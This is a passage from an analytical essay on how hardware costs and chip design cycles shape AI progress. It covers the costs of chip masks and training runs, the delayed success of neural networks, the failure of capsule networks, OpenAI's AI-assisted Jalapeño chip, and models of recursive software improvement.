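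But a $672 run won't earn anyone $1 billion by itself. At best it shows that an idea is worth testing at a larger scale, and the last test is a full training run. The larger runs in the table use the sizes from the earlier example of a laboratory's trials, with H100s rented at $3 an hour and running at 40% utilization.

| Trial | Cost | Lowest acceptable chance of success for a $1 billion payoff |
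|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL reproduction | $672 | 0.00007% |
| Last test before a full run, 10^23 FLOP | $210,000 | 0.02% |
| Chip, top of Hooker's 2020 range | $80 million | 8% |
| Full training run, 10^26 FLOP | $210 million | 21% |
| Large AI chip today | $400 million | 40% |

A full training run thus costs about half as much as a large chip, and laboratories rarely repeat one. Training costs have also risen faster than chip costs. The largest runs are now roughly 17 times as expensive as GPT-3's, which Hooker cited as just over $12 million by one estimate, while the cost of chips has risen perhaps fivefold. An algorithm that shows its value only at full scale therefore faces much the same problem as a new chip.

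The remaining difference is that an AI laboratory can learn more before spending most of the money. Chip designers can also test cheaply, by simulating a design and running it on an emulator, but they can't measure the real chip until they have paid for the whole design and the masks. A laboratory can watch the loss throughout a training run. If something goes wrong a tenth of the way through, it can stop after spending $21 million, or go back to an earlier checkpoint and try again.

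### Mistakes and payback

Fixing a serious fault in a finished chip requires new masks, and repeated corrections can take years. According to SemiAnalysis, Intel first switched on its Ice Lake server chip in December 2018 and launched it in April 2021, after six revisions. Its successor, Sapphire Rapids, had gone through 12 versions by mid-2022. NVIDIA often needs less than a year, which SemiAnalysis credits to its extensive simulation and verification. Avoiding mistakes is expensive, however. *Design Conductor* (2026), an earlier Verkor report, notes that people often put verification at more than half of total spending. IBS's estimate is lower, at $154 million of the $725 million, or 37% of the total excluding software.

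For a successful company, the delay matters far more than the cost of the masks. Rubin brought NVIDIA $20 billion in its first quarter, at least 500 times the cost of a mask set. If Rubin had been a quarter late, most customers might have bought Blackwell chips instead, but losing even a small share of sales would have cost NVIDIA more than new masks. Chip companies therefore have a strong reason to keep parts that already work.

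*Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025) proposes an extreme design in which the wiring of 16 chips contains the weights of one language model. Separate masks for all 16 chips would cost an estimated $480 million. Sharing most of the mask layers would reduce this to $65 million, but updating the model would still cost about $37 million, whereas updating a model on a GPU only requires loading a new file of weights.

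Field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits engineers can rearrange after manufacture, avoid this problem but are slower. Verkor's system designed an encryption circuit for both kinds of chip. The circuit handled more than 100 gigabits per second on a small FPGA and more than 400 in a layout for a 7 nm process.

A chip design also has to sell for long enough to recover its cost. Hooker cites Google's Jeff Dean as saying that hardware makes economic sense only if people will use it for more than three years. Development takes another three years before that, so architects who start now have to guess which calculations AI models will need from 2029 to 2032. Matrix multiplication is the safe choice and has been a very good one since 2017. A hardware unit for a new operation is much riskier, because researchers may have stopped using the operation by the time the chip arrives.

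How long repayment takes depends mostly on sales:

months to repay = development cost ÷ (chips sold per month × profit per chip)

Suppose a chip costs $400 million to develop and earns $4,000 per unit, so the company must sell 100,000 to recover its investment. NVIDIA was shipping 72,000 Rubin GPUs a month by December, and at that rate it would need about six weeks. A start-up selling 2,000 a month would need 50 months. If price-performance kept growing by 49% a year, competing chips would by then offer about five times the performance per dollar, and the start-up would probably have had to cut its price long before. A newcomer can therefore have little hope of profiting from a technical idea that would be a sensible investment for NVIDIA.

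### Suppliers, secrets and universities

Few companies can make the most advanced chips. Lapedus's *Foundryecosystem Report* lists Intel, Samsung and TSMC as the companies increasing 2 nm production, and describes acute shortages of 3 nm capacity. IBS put the cost of a 2 nm factory at $28 billion, according to TechSpot's *A 2nm-capable wafer fab will come with a $28 billion tag*. Hooker put the cost of a chip factory in 2017 at $7 billion.

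A fourth supplier needs customers as well as money. Rapidus, a Japanese company with government backing, has a working 2 nm prototype and aims to start production in 2027. But as of July, no customer had committed to buying in volume (James, 2026, *Rapidus fab roadmap examined*). Customers with $400 million at stake have good reason to prefer a factory that has already made millions of chips.

Chip design software also comes from a small group of suppliers, with Synopsys and Cadence the best known. Relying on specialists gives chip companies tools that contain decades of expertise, and those that use TSMC don't need their own factories. OpenAI considered building factories but gave up the idea because of the cost and time, according to Fortune (2024). Having so few suppliers probably does more to limit how many new chips companies can make at once than to slow the work on each one.

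Secrecy makes chip companies solve the same problems separately. Lee, Zhang and colleagues at Meta, New York University and Stanford write in *Academia x Industry* (2026) that nondisclosure agreements restrict chip design data, which is also tied to particular manufacturing processes and stored in different suppliers' formats. Much knowledge, such as why a team once allowed an exception to a timing rule, exists only in engineers' heads and may disappear if the company closes.

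Leading AI companies have become secretive too, so the contrast Hooker drew in 2020 is weaker now. But an outsider can test a guess about a secret training method within days, while testing a guess about a rival's circuit can take a whole chip project. Long chip projects also make leaks more harmful, because a rival that learns of a plan two years before launch may have time to change its own next chip.

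Customers' existing programs do much to protect NVIDIA's CUDA from competitors, and they also add to the cost of developing new hardware. IBS attributes $314 million of its $725 million cost estimate to software, more than to any other item.

University researchers can do little about this. A student can test a new optimizer for a few hundred dollars, while a 2 nm mask set would use up many research grants. Older processes are far cheaper, and several groups can share one set of masks, but a 45 nm chip is a poor guide to how the same idea would perform at 2 nm. Lee and colleagues add that universities see little of how companies plan leading chips, because that work takes years and involves confidential products. Universities can still contribute ideas through simulation, but a company usually has to pay to test them in silicon.

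### Neural networks and the long wait for GPUs

Hooker's main historical example is the neural network. By the 1960s, researchers had published backpropagation, the method for working out how each weight should change, and it was rediscovered in the 1970s and 1980s. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues used it to train a convolutional network, the type that later came to dominate image recognition. Neural networks were widely accepted only after 2010.

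Hooker blames this delay largely on the central processing unit (CPU), the standard processor of the time. A CPU is good at long sequences of varied instructions, but data has to pass through a narrow channel between processor and memory. Neural networks mostly need many simple multiplications at once. Researchers pointed out this mismatch in the 1980s, and several groups built parallel machines, but many of these suited logic programming better than neural networks. Later chips designed for neural networks were promising but short-lived, because each new version cost too much and there were too few buyers.

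Video game players eventually paid for the parallel chips. Graphics also requires many simple calculations at once, so GPUs had millions of buyers before AI researchers began using them in the 2000s. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that recognized cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs. Each GPU replaced about 4,000 cores, although no GPU of the time was close to 4,000 times as fast as a core. Much of the saving probably came from not having to coordinate so many machines.

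Hardware explains much of the delay, but not all of it. The delay was almost 50 years if counted from 1963, but researchers did not have a convolutional network trained by backpropagation until 1989, 23 years before the 2012 breakthrough in image recognition. Two decades is therefore a fairer estimate of how long the breakthrough took once the method was nearly complete. Other things were missing too. The Gradient's *Limitations of Deep Learning for Vision, and How We Might Fix Them* names large datasets alongside powerful computers. Hooker herself mentions programming languages, since LISP and Prolog, which AI researchers favored, were awkward for neural networks, and the first convenient toolkits appeared between 1992 and 2002.

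CPUs also became about 1,000 times faster between 1980 and 2010, so researchers would eventually have been able to train larger networks even without GPUs. Suitable chips in 1990 would probably have brought the breakthrough forward by years, but perhaps not by the full two decades, because large networks also need a lot of data.

### Capsule networks and the limits of the argument

Capsule networks provide a more recent test. Sara Sabour, Nicholas Frosst and Geoffrey Hinton introduced them in 2017 to help image recognition cope with changes in viewpoint. A capsule is a group of neurons that produces a list of numbers instead of a single one. The length of this vector represents how likely it is that an object or part is present, and its direction represents properties such as position and angle. A procedure called routing then connects parts to wholes:

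1. Each lower capsule predicts the output of each capsule above it.
2. The program compares the predictions with the upper capsules' actual outputs.
3. It strengthens the links where the two agree and recalculates the outputs.
4. It repeats this, usually about three times.

In their research at Google, Paul Barham and Michael Isard found that capsule networks, a type of neural network, ran reasonably well on CPUs but poorly on accelerators such as GPUs and TPUs. *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut* (2019) describes the problem. Capsule networks require many small matrix multiplications and a lot of rearranging of data, whereas GPUs and TPUs work best with a few large multiplications.

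Much of the trouble was in the software. In a blog post with the same title, acolyer (2019) explains that frameworks depended on a small set of hand-tuned kernels, none of which suited capsules. Tools that generated new kernels were unreliable. In one test with an ordinary convolution, the generated kernel was still eight times too slow after an hour of searching. The best solution was to build capsules from existing operations, which meant copying and rearranging about a hundred times as much data as necessary.

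Better software made capsule networks faster on the same kind of chip. In a student project, *Accelerating Capsule Networks with Tensor Comprehensions* (2018), Nair and Jiang made training 2.2 times as fast by using automatically generated kernels. *How to Accelerate Capsule Convolutions in Capsule Networks* (2021) reports a fourfold speedup of the capsule operation. Engineers also proposed specialized hardware, such as the design by Marchisio, Hanif and Shafique in *CapsAcc*, but a company would have needed far more demand to justify making such a chip.

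There is strong evidence that capsules had a more basic problem. *Capsule Networks Need an Improved Routing Algorithm* (Paik, Kwak and Kim, 2019) compared five routing methods with giving every link the same strength. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images, the original method scored 88.9% after two rounds of routing and 86.5% after ten. A network with equal links and no routing scored 90.9%. Only one of the five methods did better than equal or random links, and only slightly.

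In *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale*, Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues (2023) trained 121 versions of a capsule network and found no sign of the hierarchy of parts and wholes that capsules were supposed to learn. In one design with 16 capsules per layer, only about six in the fourth layer ever became active, because the training signal faded as it passed through the network. The best capsule model they found in the literature scored 60% on ImageNet, a much larger set of images, while the best Transformer-based model scored about 91%.

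Both studies found these faults in small experiments, which existing chips could handle, so hardware can't be the main reason capsule networks failed. Hardware may have delayed finding and fixing the faults, since slow experiments discourage people from trying variations. Barham and Isard's claim that rigid software makes unusual research harder is still sound, even though capsules were a poor example of a good idea held back.

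Hooker also named two techniques that 2020 chips handled badly, and expected the next few generations to correct this. One was quantization, which stores weights with fewer bits. NVIDIA's chips now have fast 4-bit arithmetic. The other was unstructured sparsity, which removes the individual weights that matter least, wherever they are. NVIDIA has mainly responded with the feature that requires two zeros in every group of four values, so freely chosen patterns still gain little. Chip companies do respond to a popular idea within a few years, but they often support only the version that is easiest to build.

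*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) calls the hardware lottery "double-edged" because concentrating on methods that suit the hardware also speeds those methods up. The Transformer is the obvious example. Nobody can say how much better a neglected alternative would have become with the same investment, so the total progress lost to the lottery can't be measured.

### What pulls the other way

The payoff from a successful AI chip has grown much faster than the cost of developing one. At NVIDIA's 75% gross margin, Rubin's first $20 billion of revenue would leave about $15 billion after the cost of making the chips. At that payoff, a chip that costs $400 million to develop would break even on average with less than a 3% chance of success. NVIDIA can therefore afford to try more designs, and riskier ones, than Hooker's figures suggest.

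Companies seem to be starting more chips. TSMC said in July that customers had taped out four times as many designs for its 2 nm process as for 3 nm at the same stage (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says 2nm has four times as many tape-outs as 3nm*), though not all of these are AI chips. TrendForce's *TSMC's 2nm Wafers Rumored to Soar to $30K Per Unit* (2025) reported that large cloud companies also planned to adopt the process by 2027, despite a reported development cost of $725 million per chip. Running more projects in parallel can shorten the time between releases, but each chip still has to wait to be manufactured.

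More importantly, large AI users now design their own chips. Google has done so for years, and Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI have followed, partly to depend less on NVIDIA. Such a company knows in advance that its chip will have at least one large user. It can rewrite its programs to fit the chip, and its AI researchers can tell the chip designers what the next models will need. This removes several of the obstacles Hooker described, at least inside the company.

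A company can save a lot of money by designing its own chips. Suppose it spends $500 million on a design, and each chip then costs half as much as buying an equivalent one. The design pays for itself once the company has replaced $1 billion of purchases. Taiwan News reported in early 2025 that Microsoft planned to spend $80 billion on AI infrastructure that year. If a company expected to replace $10 billion of purchases, it would save $5 billion, so even a 10% chance of success would be enough to justify the $500 million design cost.

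Companies that design their own chips still have to wait for them. In October 2024, Fortune reported that OpenAI had about 20 chip engineers, was working with Broadcom and TSMC, and hoped to have a chip by 2026. In February 2025, TechNode, citing Reuters, reported that OpenAI planned to send its design for manufacturing in the first half of that year, that finished chips would take about six months, and that they might not work. OpenAI had large models running on its first chip in 2026, so the project took around two years or more even with an experienced partner. According to SemiAnalysis, delays had already ended chip projects at Meta and Microsoft by 2022. A chip that closely fits a company's current models may also make it harder for that company to change direction.

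Open-source chip design could help people outside these companies, though so far it lowers only some of the costs. Commercial design software usually has an annual fee for each user, while programs such as Yosys, which turns RTL into logic gates, and OpenROAD, which arranges and wires the gates, are free. Verkor's system used both for the 7 nm version of its encryption circuit, but with ASAP7, an academic model of a 7 nm process that no factory uses, so the result shows only that free tools can produce a layout. To manufacture a chip, a team would need a real factory's design rules, usually under a nondisclosure agreement, and would still have to pay for the masks.

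## Whether AI-assisted engineering is narrowing the gap

AI tools are speeding up engineering at all three layers, but so far they seem more likely to widen the gap between software and hardware than to narrow it. OpenAI took nine months to design its first chip, and manufacturing, testing and preparing it for use will have taken longer. A faster kernel or a better training method doesn't need to be manufactured. The gap could grow much larger if AI systems take over most research on algorithms, though that depends on how much the research needs additional computing power.

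### How long Jalapeño took

OpenAI developed its Jalapeño chip with Broadcom for inference, which means running trained models. When OpenAI announced the chip in June 2026, it said the team had gone from initial design to tape-out in nine months. Tom's Hardware puts the usual time for a chip designed from scratch at one and a half to two years. Jalapeño is close to the largest chip that a lithography machine can print, and Synopsys' figure of three to four years is for a chip about half that size.

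The nine-month figure excludes much of the work before and after that period. SemiAnalysis dates the start of the project to mid-2024 and counts about 16 months from the first hiring to tape-out. Another published figure, under 20 months, runs from the first architecture to the first silicon, so it includes the time the factory took to make the chip.

| Starting point | End point | Duration | What the count leaves out |
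|---|---|---|---|
| Initial design | Tape-out | 9 months | Hiring, early planning, manufacturing, testing |
| First hiring | Tape-out | About 16 months | Manufacturing, testing |
| First architecture | First silicon | Under 20 months | Hiring, most testing, preparation for use |
| First hiring | Planned first use, end of 2026 | About 30 months | Large-scale production |

These figures are consistent. Sixteen months from mid-2024 puts tape-out in the fall of 2025, and nine months before that is early 2025, which is also when OpenAI began using its GPT-4o model on the design, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI开始优化芯片“大脑”* (2026). But Reuters reported in February 2025 that OpenAI planned to send a design for manufacture in the first half of that year. OpenAI either missed that date or replaced the design, so the nine months may not include all the engineering that went into the chip.

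In August 2026, OpenAI was still qualifying the chip for production and planned to begin deploying it by the end of the year. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) reported that the company expected only a limited number of systems in 2026 and more in 2027. As of early December, OpenAI does not seem to have announced that deployment has begun. If deployment begins in December, it will come about 13 months after tape-out.

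### How much of the speed came from AI

OpenAI says AI helped the chip's design team explore possible circuits and shortened the rounds of design, measurement and verification. SemiAnalysis considers the chip proof that AI is accelerating chip design, but also credits heavy spending, pragmatic design decisions and a very strong team. Tom's Hardware points to another cause, Broadcom's ability to reuse its existing logic, and considered it unclear how extensively the companies had used AI.

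According to Briefly's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI's tech found chip optimizations that would've taken humans*, Greg Brockman of OpenAI said the models found improvements that human designers could also have found, though it would have taken them weeks. The project took 9 to 15 months less than the normal 18 to 24 months, and a few weeks would explain only a small part of that saving.

AI may have saved more time in verification, which usually takes the most effort. It is hard to know, because OpenAI has not published a breakdown and nobody designed the same chip without AI. I would not use Jalapeño to estimate how many months AI takes off a project. The models of early 2025 were much weaker than today's, so the result may understate what AI can do now. OpenAI's second chip, "deep in development" in August, will be a somewhat better test of current models, although that team can also reuse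 parts of the first design.

### Smaller circuits in Jalapeño and AMD's chips

On November 18, 2026, OpenAI added that its models had revised the adders, the multipliers and the circuits that convert between number formats in Jalapeño's vector unit, which handles operations outside the large matrix multiplications. One new multiplier was about 15% smaller in area and finished in one clock cycle instead of two. A new adder was also about 15% smaller but no faster.

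OpenAI estimates that the changes reduced the area of the logic cells by about 13% in the vector unit and 10% in the matrix unit. The Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网) reports that tests of the first chips confirmed the improvements. Such tests can show that a smaller circuit works, but the size of the saving has to come from design software, because OpenAI did not manufacture the original circuit for comparison.

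The saving for the whole chip is smaller. For example, if the matrix units' logic took up 30% of the chip, shrinking that logic by 10% would free 3% of the chip's area. Designers could use that space for more arithmetic units or make the chip smaller and cheaper.

OpenAI then applied the same approach to important blocks of AMD's flagship GPU. AMD's engineers had already heavily optimized these blocks. OpenAI's models rewrote the RTL code, then used Synopsys' tools to check that each circuit still did the same job and to estimate its power use, speed and area. The best result was a 14% improvement in the combination of power, performance and area (PPA). That improvement can include lower power use or a smaller circuit, so it doesn't mean the GPU is 14% faster. For blocks in AMD's next flagship CPU, the gains were below 10%.

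AMD included some of the GPU changes in a design it recently sent for manufacture and saved others for later versions. The evidence for the 14% therefore comes from design tools rather than finished chips.

| Result | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Jalapeño does 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as NVIDIA's GB200 or GB300 | Measurements on working chips |
| Logic area in two units of Jalapeño is 10–13% smaller | OpenAI's estimate; working chips confirm that the new circuits function |
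| Up to 14% better PPA in blocks of an AMD GPU | Design tools |
| Less than 10% better PPA in blocks of an AMD CPU | AMD's own checks of the design |

OpenAI equates the AMD work, which took less than five months, with about a year of normal progress. That would make design work on these blocks at least 2.4 times as fast as normal. If a normal year brings a 14% improvement and the team kept up the faster pace, the blocks would improve by about 37% a year (1.14^2.4). But the easiest improvements probably came first. Even if performance per dollar rose by 14% for the whole GPU, that would equal only about four months of hardware progress at the recent rate of 49% a year.

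### What the working chips can show

The performance figures come from OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026). They are good evidence that the chip is competitive, but we can't use them to separate AI's contribution from the effect of building the chip only for inference.

They also depend on the measure. OpenAI divided each system's output by its chips' rated power, which is 700 watts for Jalapeño, 1,200 for the GB200 and 1,400 for the GB300. Multiplying by those ratings gives the output per chip:

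| Model | NVIDIA chip | Jalapeño's output per watt, relative to NVIDIA's | Jalapeño's output per chip, relative to NVIDIA's |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | GB200 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | GB300 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | GB300 | 1.5 | 0.8 |

A company short of electricity would gain from using Jalapeño, but one short of chips would get about a fifth less output from each Jalapeño than from a GB300 on the two larger models, at least when total output matters more than response time. Jalapeño finished requests in 28–57% of the time NVIDIA's systems took. NVIDIA has since begun shipping Rubin, which is the more relevant competitor for 2027.

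### Faster design shortens only part of the cycle

Suppose a chip takes 24 months from first plan to finished product, and design takes 12 of them. If AI makes design four times as fast, it takes 3 months, but the other 12 months stay the same:

new cycle = 12 ÷ 4 + 12 = 15 months

The whole cycle becomes 1.6 times as fast. Even if AI could design the chip instantly, the cycle would still take 12 months. A faster kernel is limited in the same way, because it speeds up only one part of a program.

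If each generation were still 2.25 times as fast as the last, a 15-month cycle would raise the annual factor from 1.5 to 1.9. That is probably too optimistic, because part of each generation's gain comes from better manufacturing processes and memory, which AI design tools do little to speed up, and because NVIDIA already releases a new chip every year by overlapping its projects. For NVIDIA, the main benefit of faster design may be that its architects can make decisions later, when they know more about the models the chip will run.

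AI could shorten the rest of the cycle indirectly by catching faults before tape-out. If the 24 months included a 5-month delay for a second tape-out, avoiding it would cut the 15-month cycle to 10 months. OpenAI's results for Jalapeño and AMD mostly concern smaller and faster circuits, so they provide little evidence on whether AI can find the rare faults that people miss.

Benchmarks don't yet settle whether AI-assisted engineering is narrowing the gap either. OpenAI tested five of its models on two small open-source processors, PicoRV32 and Ibex, in 9,881 scored runs. One task was to make an existing processor faster, and the other was to write a new one from a specification. GPT-6.2 Astra had the best average score for improving both processors. On PicoRV32, its score was about twice GPT-6 Astra's, which is fast progress between closely related models.

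All five models scored higher when they wrote a processor from scratch, but the rules made that task easier. A model could simplify its processor by leaving out features such as performance counters and some optional instructions. OpenAI says future tests need stricter requirements, limits on area and timing checks after physical design. It is also working with Synopsys on GPT-Synopsys, a model that can use professional chip-design tools. Real projects spend much of their time on physical design and the checks that follow it, so such a model could affect the schedule more than one that only writes good RTL.

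### AI-written kernels

Engineers can test a new kernel on an existing chip within minutes, so AI can go through many more rounds of trial and correction. OpenAI reports that AI-written kernels for selected attention and mixture-of-experts parts of its GPT-OSS model ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast on Jalapeño as versions by human experts.

The whole model speeds up by less than the selected parts do. If those parts took 60% of the running time, the model would run 1.25 to 1.36 times as fast. The human versions were for a new chip, and engineers had had little time to improve them, so they were easier to beat than NVIDIA's attention kernels, which already reach about 70% of peak speed. OpenAI designed Jalapeño to be easy for AI to program, with explicit control over where data goes and predictable timing, so the result may not carry over to other chips.

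How quickly a team can support a new model is perhaps more important. Using GPT-Astra with Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the team got three open-weight models that were not in its original plans running fast on Jalapeño within two months. A few years ago, doing this on a new chip could easily have required a large team of kernel programmers.

AI-written software could therefore also help hardware. IBS attributed $314 million of its $725 million estimate for a 2 nm chip to software. If AI halved the software cost, the total would fall to $568 million, and a project that would earn $1 billion if it succeeded would need a 57% chance of success to break even, instead of 73%. Companies could then afford to try somewhat more chips, and CUDA would give customers less reason to stay with NVIDIA. New chips would be cheaper to introduce and use, but factories would not produce them any sooner.

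### Choosing which experiments to run

A laboratory's compute limits how many algorithmic ideas it can test, so its choice of ideas matters a great deal. An AI system with good research judgment could therefore save compute as well as researchers' time.

If such a system needed half as much compute as human experts to answer the same research questions, that would be as useful for those questions as having twice as many chips. Hardware performance per dollar has recently grown by 49% a year, so a laboratory with a fixed budget would have to wait about 21 months to get the same gain from better hardware.

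Choosing experiments better can reduce the number needed only so far. If a researcher needs 20 experiments to answer a question, perfect judgment might reduce that to one or two, but not to zero. How efficiently researchers choose experiments is also only one input to algorithmic progress, so doubling that efficiency doesn't mean algorithms improve twice as fast.

The relative gap in cycle time can grow even when AI helps at both layers. Suppose a small training experiment takes two days of programming and analysis and one day of running time. If AI makes the programming and analysis four times as fast, the cycle falls from three days to one and a half. In the chip example, the same fourfold speedup reduced the cycle from 24 months to 15. A laboratory could therefore complete about 240 of these experiments in sequence per chip cycle before the speedup and about 300 after it.

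This example favors algorithms because the experiment is small. A full training run takes about two months of computing time, and AI that writes code faster won't shorten it much.

### How software research could feed on itself

Forecasters distinguish three feedback loops through which AI could speed up its own development:

- **Software:** AI systems find better algorithms and write better programs, so the same chips can run more AI researchers, or more capable ones.
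- **Chip technology:** AI systems design better chips, which then run more AI researchers.
- **Chip production:** AI systems and robots also build the factories and machines that make chips.

The software loop could start first because a laboratory can use an improvement almost immediately on chips it already has. In the chip technology loop, factories have to make new chips with each improvement, and in the chip production loop, companies have to build the factories first.

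Whether the software loop speeds up or dies out depends on the returns to research. The usual measure is r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In this argument, "software" includes algorithms. As a formula,

software efficiency ∝ (cumulative research effort)^r

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, and research effort per year is proportional to software efficiency. Each doubling of efficiency then takes

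2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time. If r is above 1, the doublings get shorter and progress accelerates. If it is below 1, ideas become harder to find faster than the AI workforce grows, and progress slows down. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

| r | First doubling | Third doubling | Fifth doubling | Total for a 32-fold gain |
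|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6 months | 8.5 months | 12 months | 44 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 30 months |
| 1.25 | 6 months | 4.5 months | 3.4 months | 23 months |

Whether r is above or below the threshold makes a limited difference over the first few doublings. With an r of 0.8, efficiency still grows 32-fold in under four years, and an r of 1.25 roughly halves that time. The difference becomes very large only if the loop continues for much longer, and the loop must eventually reach limits that the formula leaves out.

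A rough way to estimate r is

r = ln(annual factor of software progress) ÷ ln(annual factor of research effort)

If research effort has been growing threefold a year, to take a round number, the estimates of algorithmic progress from earlier sections give very different answers:

| Annual factor of algorithmic progress | Implied r |
|---|---|
| 1.5 (very small models, with data and tokenizers) | 0.4 |
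| 2.8 (language models, 2012–2023) | 0.9 |
| 10 (Anson Ho's best guess for recent years) | 2.1 |

We therefore can't determine from the available measurements which side of the threshold r is on. A different growth rate for research effort would change all three values, and that rate is also uncertain because research effort combines researchers, their skill and their compute.

### Experiments still need compute

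An obvious reply is that researchers need experiments as well as ideas. If AI systems multiply the number of researchers but not the number of chips, the researchers will spend much of their time waiting. A simple way to include this is

research per year = (AI labor)^a × (experimental compute)^(1 − a)

where a, between 0 and 1, is the importance of labor. With compute fixed, the loop accelerates only if a × r is above 1. If labor and compute matter equally, a is 0.5 and r has to be above 2. Of the three estimates above, only the highest passes, and only just.

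Defenders of the argument can answer that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If a model needs half as much compute to reach a given ability, a laboratory can train twice as many such models on the same chips. Effective compute for experiments then grows with software efficiency even though the number of chips does not, and the threshold for r goes back to 1. Choosing experiments better would also let the laboratory learn more from the same compute.

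This answer works if researchers can predict the results of large experiments from small ones. It works much less well if they have to test their ideas at close to full scale, because each new generation of models then needs experiments of its own size. I think this objection is strong, because some of the most important past gains depended on scale. But it applies less to research on data filtering, post-training and kernels, where researchers can often run useful tests with far less compute than a full training run.

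The estimates of r, like the rates of algorithmic progress behind them, come from years when training compute grew quickly, so they are probably too high for a period when the number of chips stays the same.

### A million researchers are not a million times as fast

Research also can't be divided perfectly among researchers. Some steps have to wait for others, and researchers who work at the same time often try the same idea. Estimates of r based on past data already include some of this effect, because human researchers have the same problem. But the number of human researchers grew over decades, whereas a laboratory could start a million copies of an AI system in a day. These copies would have the same training and probably similar ideas, so they could duplicate one another's work more than people do. However, AI researchers could also become faster or more capable instead of more numerous,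 which wouldn't create more duplication.

Tasks that AI can't yet do also limit how much it speeds up research. If AI does 90% of the work of a research project in almost no time and people do the remaining 10% at their usual speed, the project finishes 10 times as fast. If AI does 99%, it finishes 100 times as fast. Automating the last few tasks therefore speeds up a project far more than automating the first few, and a laboratory where AI writes nearly all the code may still be limited by the time people take to check results or decide what to do next.

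If these limits stop the software loop, further progress will depend more on how many chips companies can make. AI-assisted design helps a little, since making a chip 3% smaller lets a factory cut about 3% more chips from each wafer. To make many more than that, chip companies need additional factories, machines and memory, and designing circuits faster does not shorten the time it takes to build a factory.
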